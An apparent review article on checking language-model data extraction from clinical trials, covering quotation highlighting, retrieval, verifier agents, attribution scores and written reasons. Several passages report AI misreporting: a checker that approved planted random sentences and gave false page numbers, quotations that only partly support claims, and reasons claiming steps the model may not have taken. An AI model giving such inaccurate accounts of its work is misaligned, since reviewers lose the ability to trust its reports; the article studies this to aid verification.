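The software accepts the best match if it scores at least 0.8. The method highlighted a region for about 92% of 18,580 quotations from 1,020 chemistry papers, compared with 43.6% for an ordinary text search and 19.1% for a method that used boxes computed in advance. Six members of the researchers' laboratory checked the results and found the highlight exactly right for 91.9% of the quotations they reviewed. Almost all the others had no usable highlight, which a reviewer will at least notice.

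Approximate matching can accept a quote that contains the wrong number. Suppose the abstract of the invented trial contains the sentence "The mean change in the drug arm at 12 weeks was -4.2", and the model misquotes the number as -3.8. Eleven of the twelve words match, giving a score of 0.92, so the software accepts the match. It highlights only the matching words, so it would leave the -4.2 unmarked, and a reviewer who sees a highlight and moves on will miss the error.

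Trial reports are full of symbols that text conversion damages. *ROBoto2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for judging the risk of bias in trials, and its screenshot includes a paragraph from a nasal spray trial. In the converted text, a confidence interval runs from "À0.5 to 0.5" and the P value reads "P ¼ 0.84". The "À" was evidently a minus sign and the "¼" an equals sign, so a plain search for "-0.5" would find nothing.

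### Tables, figures and scans

The meaning of a table cell depends on its row label and column heading, which may be many lines away in the stored text. A continuous quotation that includes both the heading and the cell must also include everything between them. A value such as "0.6" may also occur several times on a page, and it is too short for approximate matching. When a number is repeated, Ahuja and colleagues choose the occurrence nearest to the supporting quotation and to the terms in the column definition. If the page layout is complicated, the stored text may also be in the wrong order.

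A text search cannot find a number that a person reads off a plotted curve, because the number does not exist as text. *OpenExtract* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for health reviews that processes only text and misses information in tables and figures.

A scanned article has no searchable text until software converts its images with optical character recognition (OCR). *RefVerifier* (2026), a system for checking references, does this whenever a PDF has no text of its own. OCR introduces errors. In an audit of 59 extraction records, *TASCopilot* reports one correct value whose quotation had a colon in place of the decimal point. If that happened to the invented trial, the reviewer would see a correct -4.2 beside the quotation "-4:2" and would have to check the page image.

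### Searching for a passage

Software can also look for a passage after the model has answered, without asking the model for a quotation. A common method is BM25, which ranks sentences by the words they share with a query. The query might be the column definition, the value or both. Each shared word adds

idf × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

to a sentence's score. Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the sentence, and k and b are settings that limit the credit for repetition and for long sentences. The term idf gives more weight to rare words:

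idf = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of sentences and n is the number containing the word. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) uses this version with k = 1.2 and b = 0.75. In a trial report of 200 sentences, a word that occurs in one sentence, such as "opaque", has an idf of 4.9. A word that occurs in 80, such as "patients", has an idf of 0.9.

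BM25 works well if the query and the article use the same words. *FDARxBench* (2026) tested it on drug labels, which have standard sections and phrasing. For factual questions, BM25's top result achieved a recall of 0.56, compared with 0.42 for the better of two embedding methods, which compare numerical representations of meaning. On risk-of-bias questions, Chintalapati and colleagues found that an embedding method did better than BM25. It ranked the experts' chosen passage first for 27% of questions and in the top three for 46%, compared with 14% and 27% for BM25. A question about whether the allocation sequence was concealed shares almost no words with a sentence about sealed opaque envelopes.

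A highlighted passage can also contain matching words without supporting the extracted data. In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a study of health records, BM25's recall was 98.8% when the retrieved text only had to match in wording, but 45.8% when it had to have the right meaning.

Searching for the source passage after the model has extracted an answer has a further weakness if the query includes the extracted value. Specific numbers are rare terms, so BM25 gives them great weight. If the model extracts -3.8, the search will find the cell containing -3.8 as readily as it would find -4.2, whichever is correct. The highlight therefore shows only that the number appears in the source, although it looks like independent evidence for the extraction.

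Achterberg and colleagues instead search before the model answers. Their software splits an article into overlapping segments and gives the model only the three most relevant to the question. The model therefore at least has the passage when it answers, but if the search misses the right segment, the value may be missing too.

### A second reading in EviSearch

Ahuja and colleagues built EviSearch around a second reading of each cited page. One AI agent receives the whole article as text and page images. Another starts with no pages and retrieves them by searching the text, so it cannot find numbers that appear only in figures. A third extracts the values independently, then receives the other two agents' answers and decides on a final value for each column.

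A verifier reads the page cited for each candidate value, again as text and image, and has to answer the column's question before it compares its answer with the candidate. It then returns a page, a quotation, the type of evidence (text, table or figure) and a verdict on whether the answers match. The verifier answers first because, if it started from a candidate such as -3.8, it could find that number on the page and stop without working out which column reports the "mean change in the drug arm at 12 weeks".

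Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, used the opposite order. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, a completed spreadsheet and five source documents at a time, and asked it to find mistakes. It caught 2 of the 39 errors they had planted. They had also pasted random sentences into four cells. The model marked three of these as correctly extracted and gave false page numbers for two. The model's age and the amount of material in each prompt may explain much of this poor performance. Still, a page number from an AI checker does not mean that the checker compared the entry with the page.

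EviSearch records a page, a quotation and a type of evidence for every value it admits to its table. The verifier reproduced 98.9% of these values, while the system's accuracy was 91.7%. Accuracy is also lowered by omissions, which leave no value to reproduce, and by partly complete answers. The agents and the verifier all run on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, so a heading that misleads the agents could also mislead the verifier.

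To place the highlight, the software first searches for the value as printed. For a derived value, it searches for the numbers in the agent's stated calculation. If neither search works, it highlights the supporting passage. The software highlighted a region for 99.1% of admitted values. For 73% of numeric values, the highlight contained every number, and for another 9% it contained some of them. The remaining 18% were values that do not appear on the cited page, such as the results of calculations. Most of these presumably still had a highlight, but the reviewer would not find the number in it.

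When Ahuja and colleagues kept only the values that the verifier reproduced, 53% of the deleted values were correct. One reason is that the verifier checks only the pages it receives and can overlook a number in a dense table, an error it cannot distinguish from a true absence. The other is that correct values far outnumbered wrong ones, so even a low rate of wrongful rejection produced many of the deletions. At an accuracy of roughly 92%, about 920 of every 1,000 entries would be correct and about 80 faulty, many of them perhaps omissions. The rule deleted values in 2.1% of cells, or 21 in every 1,000. About 11 of these were correct, little more than 1% of all correct entries, and about 10 were wrong.

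The final design therefore keeps a value that the verifier cannot reproduce, shows the extracting agent's quotation and flags the cell for a person to check. The third agent still receives the verifier's objections, which led it to correct 0.38% of cells and introduce errors into 0.34%. Under the deletion rule, the verifier corrected 0.26% and introduced errors into 0.34%. Ahuja and colleagues tested the system on only one disease, so these small differences may not hold elsewhere.

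### Quotations that support only part of a claim

A quotation can be genuine without fully supporting the extracted entry it accompanies. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in clinical question answering. They gave 14 models 222 synthetic questions answerable from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told the models to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Eleven models attached a genuine quotation to more than 90% of their claims, but across all 14 models, the quotations fully supported only 33.8% to 79.0% of the claims they accompanied. Claude Opus 5 had a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims and full support for 37.1%.

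The quotations usually left out some of the evidence for the claims, but they seldom contradicted them. In one answer, the model advised a pregnant woman to take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, but the passage it quoted recommended aspirin without giving a starting date. Much of the missing evidence was in guideline sections that the model had read. When another model searched those sections for the missing evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a language model to judge support, and it agreed well with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims (kappa 0.86 and 0.81). Explicitly telling the models to support every point improved most of their scores, though a gap remained.

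An extracted value, like a clinical claim, has several parts. Entering -4.2 under "mean change in the drug arm at 12 weeks" specifies a statistic, a trial arm and a time point as well as a number. The quotation "-4.2" supports only the number. Quoting the column heading and row label too would support the rest, so extraction prompts should require both.

Citations support claims less well when models cite whole papers. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on open biomedical research questions, almost all the citations pointed to real publications, but the cited paper fully supported the claim in only 41.2% of cases for DeepSeek-V4, 29.8% for Qwen3.6 and 4.1% for GLM-5.1. The AI judges read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed support that appeared only in the full text. *Med-V1* (2026) checked GPT-5 citations that included a DOI, the standard identifier for an article. Of those that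 led to a real article, 47.5% did not support the claim even in part, compared with more than 80% for the older GPT-4o.

These rates show why a working link is weak evidence that a source supports a claim. They do not carry over directly to data extraction, where the model already has the right article and cannot cite the wrong one. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, also distinguishes a source that exists from one that supports the specific claim.

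### Passages in a dual review

Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *EVISTREAMS*, built a platform for dental guidelines that combines source passages with a process close to independent extraction. It shows each value with a quotation and a page number. They report that the commercial platform Covidence also gives a quotation for each suggestion but does not link it to a place in the article. In EviStreams, two reviewers complete the same form without seeing each other's entries, and a third person settles any differences. A reviewer who changes a value attaches a new quotation, and the record contains the model's answer, both reviewers' answers and the final decision.

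The reviewers are blinded to each other, but both start from a form that the AI has already filled in. Each is therefore verifying the AI's answers rather than extracting data independently, and the same answer can influence both. If the model enters -3.8 with a quotation that appears to support it and both reviewers accept it, the third person has no disagreement to settle.

Kosuri and colleagues conclude that field definitions affect quality far more than the choice of model. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 125 studies from four sets of reviews. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of entered values that are right with the share of wanted values that the model found. Claude and Gemini scored within 0.03 of each other on every set, and GPT trailed by up to about 0.05. They then removed the hints, rules and examples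 from the field definitions, leaving only the descriptions. The full definitions did better in 40 of 51 comparisons, by 0.049 on average.

That average depends heavily on one form, on diagnostic tests for oral cancer, where Claude's score fell from 0.724 to 0.247 without the extra detail. Leaving out that form halves the average gain to 0.023, and the median gain across all comparisons was 0.014. The usual gain from a fuller definition was therefore no larger than the difference between models, but the gain for a confusing form was very large. The researchers had also refined the definitions on papers from the same reviews they used for scoring. Fuller definitions are still worth writing, because a team can rewrite one in minutes and a highlight is of little use to a reviewer who does not know what the column means.

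### Five kinds of value under a highlight

| Kind of value | Entry | What a good highlight shows | What the reviewer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 240 randomised | The sentence with the number randomised | Check that it is a count and not a target |
| Printed beside lookalikes | -4.2 at 12 weeks | The cell, with its row label and column heading | Match the arm, date and statistic to the form |
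| Derived | SD of 6.5 | The SE of 0.6, its heading and the 118 people analysed | Check the formula and the calculation |
| Judged | Allocation concealed | The sentence on sealed opaque envelopes | Decide whether envelopes are enough |
| Not reported | No data on serious adverse events | Nothing | Search the article and its supplements |

With a highlight, a reviewer can check the first entry in seconds. To check the 12-week result, the reviewer also needs to see the table's headings, which show whether the value comes from the wrong date or arm, or is a standard error entered as an SD. Such errors are common. Kosuri and colleagues examined 1,003 disagreements between the models and the reference data in 52 studies, chosen partly because the models had done badly on them. They attributed 298 of the disagreements to model errors, and 160 of these involved the wrong arm, time point, group of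 patients, denominator or treatment schedule.

The two numbers used to calculate the SD may be on different pages, and scattered evidence is harder for software to retrieve. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), retrieval got much worse as claims needed more sentences to support them. If an EviSearch agent writes out 0.6 × √118, the software can highlight both numbers. If the agent gives only 6.5, the software has nothing on the page to match. Calculated values also cause disputes about the right entry. In 24% of the disagreements that Kosuri and colleagues examined, the reference followed an unstated convention, such as back-calculating the SD, while the model gave the literal value.

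Reviewers can still disagree about items that require judgement, even when a tool finds the right passage. Reviewers using Chintalapati and colleagues' tool voted on fewer than a fifth of the passages it retrieved, and 78.0% of those votes were favourable. Yet they replaced the model's answer 42.4% of the time. Some of those answers were probably poor because the model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. But two reviewers who used the tool on the same 20 trials also disagreed with each other, reaching a kappa of only 0.40.

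When their system enters "not reported", Ahuja and colleagues require it to list the pages it read and what those pages contain about the item. The list does not prove that the item is absent, but a reviewer can see which pages are left to search.

### Omissions

Highlights mark only what the model found, so a reviewer can check and approve every highlighted passage and still miss an omission. Of the 298 model errors that Kosuri and colleagues identified, 138 were omissions. In 75 of these, a table of results was missing a whole row, such as one for a subgroup or a secondary time point. In the other 63, the model entered "not reported" for a number that appears plainly in the article. A reviewer can question a "not reported" entry, but a missing row leaves nothing to check, so the reviewer has to know from the article that the row should exist.

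Stewart-Evans and colleagues give the clearest count of how many relevant passages a model can miss. In their scoping review of health goals in town and country planning, one reviewer copied every relevant excerpt from the source documents under five headings, such as strengths, weaknesses and principles for putting a policy into practice. The team then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the same for ten of the documents. The model returned 26 relevant excerpts when given the review's protocol and a short prompt, and 47 when given fuller definitions and worked examples, compared with the reviewer's 206.

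The model missed the most excerpts in the documents with the most to extract. From one document, the reviewer took 39 excerpts, while the model took 4 with the short prompt and 2 with the long one. From another, the reviewer took 64, while the model took 4 with the short prompt and 16 with the long one. The model also put about a third of its excerpts under the wrong heading, so they were missing from the right one.

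The paper reports precision above 90% across all items and recall below 25%. Precision is the share of returned items that are right, and recall is the share of wanted items that the model returned. The precision figure is overstated, because for the five headings the long prompt's score counts 3 false positives, while the researchers' tally of excerpts lists 23 as irrelevant. The low recall matters more for verification, because a reviewer who inspects only the returned excerpts can estimate precision but not recall.

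The study does not show how often current models omit trial data. It used one model from 2024, deliberately simple prompts and open-ended headings that two people might apply differently. A single reviewer produced the reference and also judged the model's output. The reference was incomplete, since the model found 13 new excerpts with the short prompt and 10 with the long one, though it put some of them under the wrong heading. There is much less to omit when a column is for one number in one table cell than when it is for "strengths". Extracting lists of adverse events, subgroups and outcomes is closer to the task in this study, because the reviewer does not know how many entries to expect.

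Running the extraction again may recover some omissions. In the document with 64 excerpts, the two prompts together found 24, and only one excerpt appeared in both sets. Comparing the two outputs would therefore have shown a reviewer that each was incomplete, but the reviewer would have had to read the document to find the 40 excerpts that both missed.

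## Feature attribution

Feature attribution scores each part of a model's input, such as a word or a sentence, by how much it influenced the output. Software often displays the scores by colouring the most influential words most strongly. The result can look just like a highlighted source passage, but the colours show which words influenced the model, not whether those words support the extracted value.

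### Influence and support

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds the sources that influenced an output, from corroborative attribution, which finds the sources that support it. Feature attribution is contributive, while showing a source passage is corroborative. Researchers call both simply "attribution". *A Large Language Model Based Pipeline for Review of Systems Entity Recognition* (2025), for instance, uses the word for matching an extracted item to the wording of a clinical note, which is corroborative.

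If "120" is coloured in a trial report and no label explains the colour, the reviewer cannot tell whether it means that the article gives 120 as the number of people assigned to the drug or that those characters affected the model's answer.

### How software calculates the scores

The most direct method is to delete a sentence and run the model again. The deletion score, or leave-one-out score, is the resulting fall in the log-probability of the value:

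deletion score = log p(value | whole report) − log p(value | report without the sentence)

If the score is near zero, the model would have been about as likely to enter the value without that sentence.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are passages and the winnings are the probability of the value. Let v(S) be that probability when the model receives only the passages in the set S. In a report of n passages, the Shapley value of passage i is

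φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S plus i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. This is the average rise in probability from adding passage i, over all possible orders of adding the passages. The number of sets is astronomical for a long text, so software samples random orders. *TracLLM* (2025) warns that a few orders give poor results and many are very expensive.

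A linear surrogate is a simple equation that imitates the model. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove each sentence with probability one half, record the probability p of the original answer, and repeat this with new random selections. They then fit

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x is 1 for a sentence left in and 0 for a sentence removed. The weights w are the attribution scores. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits answers that depend on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

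Gradient methods estimate how the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word inside the model. A common version, input × gradient, multiplies those numbers (h) by the corresponding gradients and adds up the results:

score = Σ h × ∂(log p) / ∂h

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between a blank input and the real one. Computing either the gradient or this average requires access to the model's internals. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) had to record the model's activations at each layer and then work backwards from the output to score the words of clinical prompts. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) add in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that estimates from tiny changes can understate the effect of deleting text.

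For one value from a trial report of 200 sentences, the costs are roughly as follows.

| Method | Runs of the model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 201 | Probability of the value |
| Shapley values, exact | About 10⁶⁰ | Probability of the value |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | About 20,000 | Probability of the value |
| ContextCite | 32, if as many suffice as in its tests | Probability of the value |
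| Input × gradient | 1, forwards and backwards | Model internals |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 30, forwards and backwards | Model internals |

If the model fills in the whole form in one response, the same deletions can be used to score every column, but deletion scores take 26,733 runs per trial if the software sends a separate prompt for each of 133 columns. Some commercial services also do not return the probabilities.

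*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces the computation needed for deletion scores more than 300-fold by reusing earlier calculations, testing whole paragraphs before sentences, and running a smaller model from the same family. With the last shortcut, the scores partly describe a different model. The number of runs in Liaw and colleagues' method does not grow with the length of the text, and the method's accuracy is mathematically guaranteed if complicated interactions between words have little effect. The method requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it on a model with only about a billion parameters.

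Attention weights, which control how much each word draws on other words inside the model, once seemed an alternative that needed less computation. Researchers argued for years over whether they explain anything, as in Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged the weights, the results came close to ContextCite's on Llama-3-8B but were poor on Phi-3-mini. The method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) does better by learning which of the model's sets of attention weights to count. It matches deletion-based methods with less computation, so the weights contain useful information, though a plain average is unreliable.

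### The same number in two places

Suppose that "120 randomised" appears in both the abstract and the flow diagram of the invented trial. The model's probability of answering 120 is 0.98 with both passages, 0.97 with either one alone and 0.02 with neither. For each passage,

deletion score = ln 0.98 − ln 0.97 = 0.01

Shapley value = ½ × (0.97 − 0.02) + ½ × (0.98 − 0.97) = 0.48

Both calculations are correct. The deletion score is only 0.01 because either passage is enough on its own. A reviewer who took that score to mean "irrelevant" would be wrong, since removing both passages lowers the probability by 0.96. The Shapley values divide that 0.96 equally between the two passages.

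But Shapley values of 0.48 do not show that the article states the number twice. The model might instead need both passages, for example to calculate a standard deviation. If the probability were 0.98 with both passages and 0.02 otherwise, each passage would again get ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.96 = 0.48. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes a related criticism, proving that Shapley values give credit to a fully redundant member of a pair.

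More repetition makes each passage look weaker. If the article stated the number in four places, any one of which was enough, each would get a Shapley value of about 0.24 and a deletion score near zero. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the same pattern for duplicated training examples. A reviewer needs the opposite, because a number that the article repeats consistently is better supported.

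Linear surrogates can also fit poorly when passages repeat the same information. An ordinary linear fit to the four probabilities in the example gives the two passages equal weight, but it predicts a probability of 0.85 when only one passage is present, and the true figure is 0.97. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such failures when many sentences contain the same information, and suggest holding out a few deletions to test the fit.

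### A faithful explanation of a wrong value

Suppose the model enters 0.6 as the standard deviation, and a perfectly faithful attribution highlights "SE 0.6" in the results table. The attribution shows the reviewer which cell the number came from, but not that the model used the number wrongly. It would have highlighted the same cell if the form had asked for the standard error, and 0.6 would then have been correct.

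Cohen-Wang and colleagues see an advantage in contributive attribution here. It leads the reviewer to the text that the model misread, while a search for supporting evidence might find nothing, because nothing in the article supports an SD of 0.6. The reviewer still has to read the label there as well as the number.

Feature attribution might not highlight the heading "SE" at all. If the model ignored the heading, deleting it would leave the answer unchanged, and a faithful attribution score for it would be zero. A display that fades words with little influence would then make the heading harder to see.

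Text that resembles the source of an answer can also get a high score. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' word-level examples, Llama-3-8B correctly answers that the third quarter of an American football game was scoreless. The text about the scoreless third quarter gets the highest score, 14.1, but a similar phrase about the first quarter gets the second highest, 7.1. In the invented trial, the 24-week column could likewise get a high score even when the model correctly extracts the 12-week result.

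### Values without an influential passage

When a model answers "not reported", usually no passage influenced the answer. If the article never mentions serious adverse events, deleting any one sentence doesn't change the answer, so every deletion score is near zero. The Shapley values also sum to nearly zero if the model would give the same answer to an empty page. The scores are again near zero if the article does report the events but the model overlooked the sentence, so the reviewer sees nothing highlighted in either case.

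The exception is a sentence that lowers the probability of "not reported", but not enough to change the model's answer. For example, deleting a sentence about two patients admitted with seizures might raise that probability from 0.80 to 0.95, which would give the sentence a negative score of ln 0.80 − ln 0.95 = −0.17. Displaying negative scores might lead reviewers to some omissions, but only those where the omitted text had this partial effect.

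A correct, printed value can also have no influential passage if the model already learned it in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by training models on some of the documents that they later supplied with cybersecurity questions. For the four methods they compared, agreement between the passage rankings before and after this training was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement at the top of the list. The methods also could not distinguish passages whose content the model had already learned from new ones. The best result was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5.

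A published trial may well be in a language model's training data, so the model could fill in an entry from memory. The sentence reporting 240 people randomised could then score near zero even though it fully supports the entry, and software that hid low-scoring passages would remove the evidence the reviewer needs. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether an answer drew on the supplied text or on the model's memory, and reached an F1 of up to 0.96. Relying on the wrong source raised the risk of error by 30% to 70%, but relying on the right one did not guarantee a correct answer.

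Text the model has already written can also hide the influence of the trial report. In *ContextCite*'s example, a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. Attribution may find no source for the age, because it follows from the sentence the model has just written. Many extraction prompts require a quotation before the value, which creates the same problem. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through the intermediate text. This improved scores on faithfulness tests by an average of 11% on two sets of questions.

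### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers usually test an attribution by changing the input. They keep only the highest-scoring passages and see whether the model gives the same answer, which tests sufficiency. They also remove those passages and see whether the answer changes, which tests comprehensiveness. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) combines the two:

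gap = match with the original answer, top passages only − match with the original answer, top passages removed

A large gap supports the attribution. In the two-passage example, suppose the software selects only the abstract and measures the match by the probability of the answer, 120. That probability is 0.97 both with the abstract alone and with only the abstract removed, so the gap is zero even though the abstract is enough to produce the answer.

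Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. If a methods section reads "We assigned 120 people to the drug. Of these, 118 completed the trial", deleting the first sentence makes "these" refer to some other group. The altered text may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a test as valid only if the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way, a condition that few existing models are likely to meet.

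A test's design can also favour particular methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that an attribution may score better simply because the altered input keeps more of the text. Trinh and colleagues found that tests based on probabilities favour methods built on the same principle. For example, a test that measures the effect of deleting the top passage favours deletion scores.

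### Attribution on medical text

Two methods can perform almost equally well on a test and still highlight different words. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, studied a classifier that predicts whether medical studies are methodologically rigorous. They scored the importance of every word or word fragment in 200 study records, deliberately chosen to include many difficult ones. They masked the fragments in order of importance and averaged the change in the classifier's probability. The average change was 0.222 for an approximation of Shapley values and 0.225 for integrated gradients, but the two methods' scores for individual fragments had a correlation of only 0.367.

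Both methods gave weight to sensible words, such as "randomized", "blind" and "pilot". GPT-4o, which had to estimate the importance of words by masking them and studying the results, scored below 0.03 and cost about a dollar per record. Zhou and colleagues also note that the classifier splits words into fragments, so the importance scores may not apply to units people can interpret, especially with numbers. A model might split -4.2 into a minus sign, a 4, a decimal point and a 2, each with its own score.

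Their classifier assigned one label to each record, which is simpler than finding 133 values in a full article. No published study appears to have tested attribution scores on data extraction from trial reports.

### Finding errors with attribution scores

Attribution could help reviewers if unusual scores indicated errors, but the evidence is mixed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when given only the most influential sentences than when given the whole text. *OmniTrace* (2026) measured the share of a model's attention that went to its sources. A low share indicated wrong answers about audio recordings for one model, but not for another model or for other kinds of input.

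Results from medical images are less encouraging. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether influence maps could identify mistakes that the classifier's confidence missed. Adding the maps never improved error detection by more than 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one of the two classifiers, the relationship between the maps and correct answers reversed from one hospital to another.

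*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes the most relevant experiment with people. It asked participants with legal and administrative backgrounds to decide whether claims about confidentiality agreements were true. Participants could see a small language model's prediction and confidence, and one group also saw highlights of the most influential words, chosen by input × gradient. When the model was right, participants were right 87.0% of the time with highlights and 84.2% without. When it was wrong, they were right 14.8% of the time with highlights and 26.9% without.

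These figures suggest that highlights made people accept more wrong answers, but the experiment is too noisy to establish that. Under slightly different conditions, two other groups who saw no highlights were right 28.1% and 14.3% of the time when the model was wrong. The study shows that highlights brought no consistent benefit, and every group did worse than the model alone.

In a follow-up, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues told participants that the model was probably wrong. The highlights then often helped people find the relevant part of the agreement, because the model had located the right evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The "SE 0.6" entry is the same type of error. In such cases, the highlights give people a place to start reading, as a good source passage would. *From principles to practice* likewise recommends that developers of generative clinical AI treat explainability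 more as tracing and verifying statements than as feature attribution.

Favourable ratings from users are weaker evidence because they don't measure how many errors people find. Participants who tried *CafGa* (2025), a tool for customising attributions, reported a better understanding of the model. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) surveyed people on whether coloured scores had helped them understand outputs.

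### Debugging prompts and auditing many reports

Attribution is easier to justify for the people who write the prompts and choose the model. Suppose a model keeps entering 24-week results in a 12-week column. The team could delete "at 12 weeks" from the column definition and rerun a few of the wrong entries. If a wrong value such as -3.8 is just as likely without the phrase, the phrase isn't affecting the output, and the team should reword it or make it more prominent.

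*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) supports this use. It examines why models produced a wrong word instead of the right one, and finds that they sometimes gave too little weight to relevant parts of the input. On three of four benchmarks, scores for the input words were enough to explain most failures. On mathematics problems, many failures remained unexplained even after more detailed analysis of the model's internals, so attribution may help less with derived values such as the SD.

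Attribution can also show that a model relied on the wrong section. Introductions often describe earlier trials, and a model might take a sample size from one of them. Deleting one section at a time would expose this, and would take 11 runs for an article with ten sections. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found that the effect of deleting a whole paragraph closely matched the sum of the scores for its sentences (a correlation of 0.97), which suggests that deleting larger blocks of text loses little information. However, they tested this on general-knowledge questions. In an article, if the number also appears in the abstract, deleting the section the model used might not change its answer.

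Averaging scores across many reports can reveal patterns in a model's behaviour that no single entry would show. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* ranked the words that most influenced a classifier of Chinese clinical notes and compared the top ten with treatment guidelines. Two matched a guideline item directly and seven matched indirectly. The remaining term, "meniscus injury", may have been an artefact of the data. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an early experiment in which participants used word-importance scores to identify and remove misleading words from a text classifier, which then performed better on new data.

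## The model's written reasons

A model can also explain an entry in writing. Unlike coloured words or highlighted passages, a written reason can set out a calculation or a judgement. But written reasons tend to mix statements about the trial report with statements about what the model did, and a reviewer can check only those about the report.

### Reasoning, justifications and verdicts

Extraction software may present any of these as the reason for a value:

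- **Reasoning written before the answer.** The model writes out steps and then gives the value, a method known as chain of thought. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, do this in a separate block of text that the user may never see.
- **A justification written afterwards.** The model has already entered 6.5 and then explains it.
- **A verdict by a second model.** Another model receives the entry and the trial report, and writes whether it accepts the entry and why.

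The order of the reasoning and the answer matters because a language model produces text piece by piece, using what it has already written as input. Reasoning can therefore influence the answer only if it is written first, though even then it does not always do so.

Long and colleagues require reasoning before the answer in MAKMAO, their extraction platform. For each question, the model has to:

1. Search the article for quotations relevant to the question.
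2. Explain in detail how the quotations answer it, or that the article does not contain the answer.
3. Give an answer based on the quotations.

The software enforces this with an output format that has a field for each step. For allocation concealment in the invented trial, the model would quote the sentence on sealed opaque envelopes, explain that staff could not see the next assignment through them, and answer "yes". Because the prompt specifies relevant quotations rather than supporting ones, the model can also quote evidence against its eventual answer.

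The fixed order does not guarantee that the answer came from the quotations. Long and colleagues also ran the prompt on GPT-5, a reasoning model. Such a model reasons before it fills in the first field, so it may reach an answer before it writes down any quotation, and the explanation field then holds a justification for that answer. Long and colleagues excluded GPT-5's results because its training data had probably included the published review whose table they were trying to reproduce. A model that recalled an answer from that table could still have supplied genuine quotations and a sensible explanation.

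MAKMAO can also produce verdicts. Several copies of a small model answer the same question, and another model compares their answers with one another and with the article. It then writes a combined answer with an explanation and quotations. The explanation cannot show how the copies reached their answers, because the comparing model receives only written text from the copies. A reviewer can use the quotations like any others.

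### One written reason, line by line

Suppose the form asks for the standard deviation of the 12-week change in the drug arm. The model enters 6.5 and gives a five-line reason.

| Line of the reason | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|
| "The results table gives -4.2 (SE 0.6) for the drug arm at 12 weeks." | Find the cell and read its row label and column heading |
| "SE means standard error, so 0.6 is not the standard deviation." | Read the table's heading or footnote |
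| "The investigators analysed 118 people in the drug arm." | Find the number and confirm that it applies to the 12-week result |
| "SD = SE × √n = 0.6 × √118 = 6.5." | Compare the formula with the review's protocol and repeat the calculation |
| "I consulted the flow diagram to confirm the sample size." | No check is possible |

A reviewer who opens the flow diagram may find 118 there. That would confirm the sample size, but not that the model consulted the diagram. The software may have sent the model only the article's text, without the image of the diagram. If the model's reason instead read "The flow diagram also gives 118", it would be a claim about the trial report, which the reviewer could check.

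The reason also omits the assumption that the SE belongs to a plain average of the patients' changes. Multiplying the SE by √n recovers the standard deviation only in that case. Investigators often adjust their averages for differences between patients at the start of the trial, and the formula then gives a different quantity. A reviewer who didn't know to check this assumption could confirm every checkable line and still approve a wrong value.

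A form could ask for only the useful parts of a reason:

- A quotation for each number, with its row label, column heading and page.
- The formula with the numbers filled in, so that software can repeat the arithmetic.
- Any assumption the formula needs, with the passage that establishes it.
- Other values in the report that could be mistaken for the right one, and the part of the column definition that rules them out.
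- For a judged item, the criterion and the passages on both sides.

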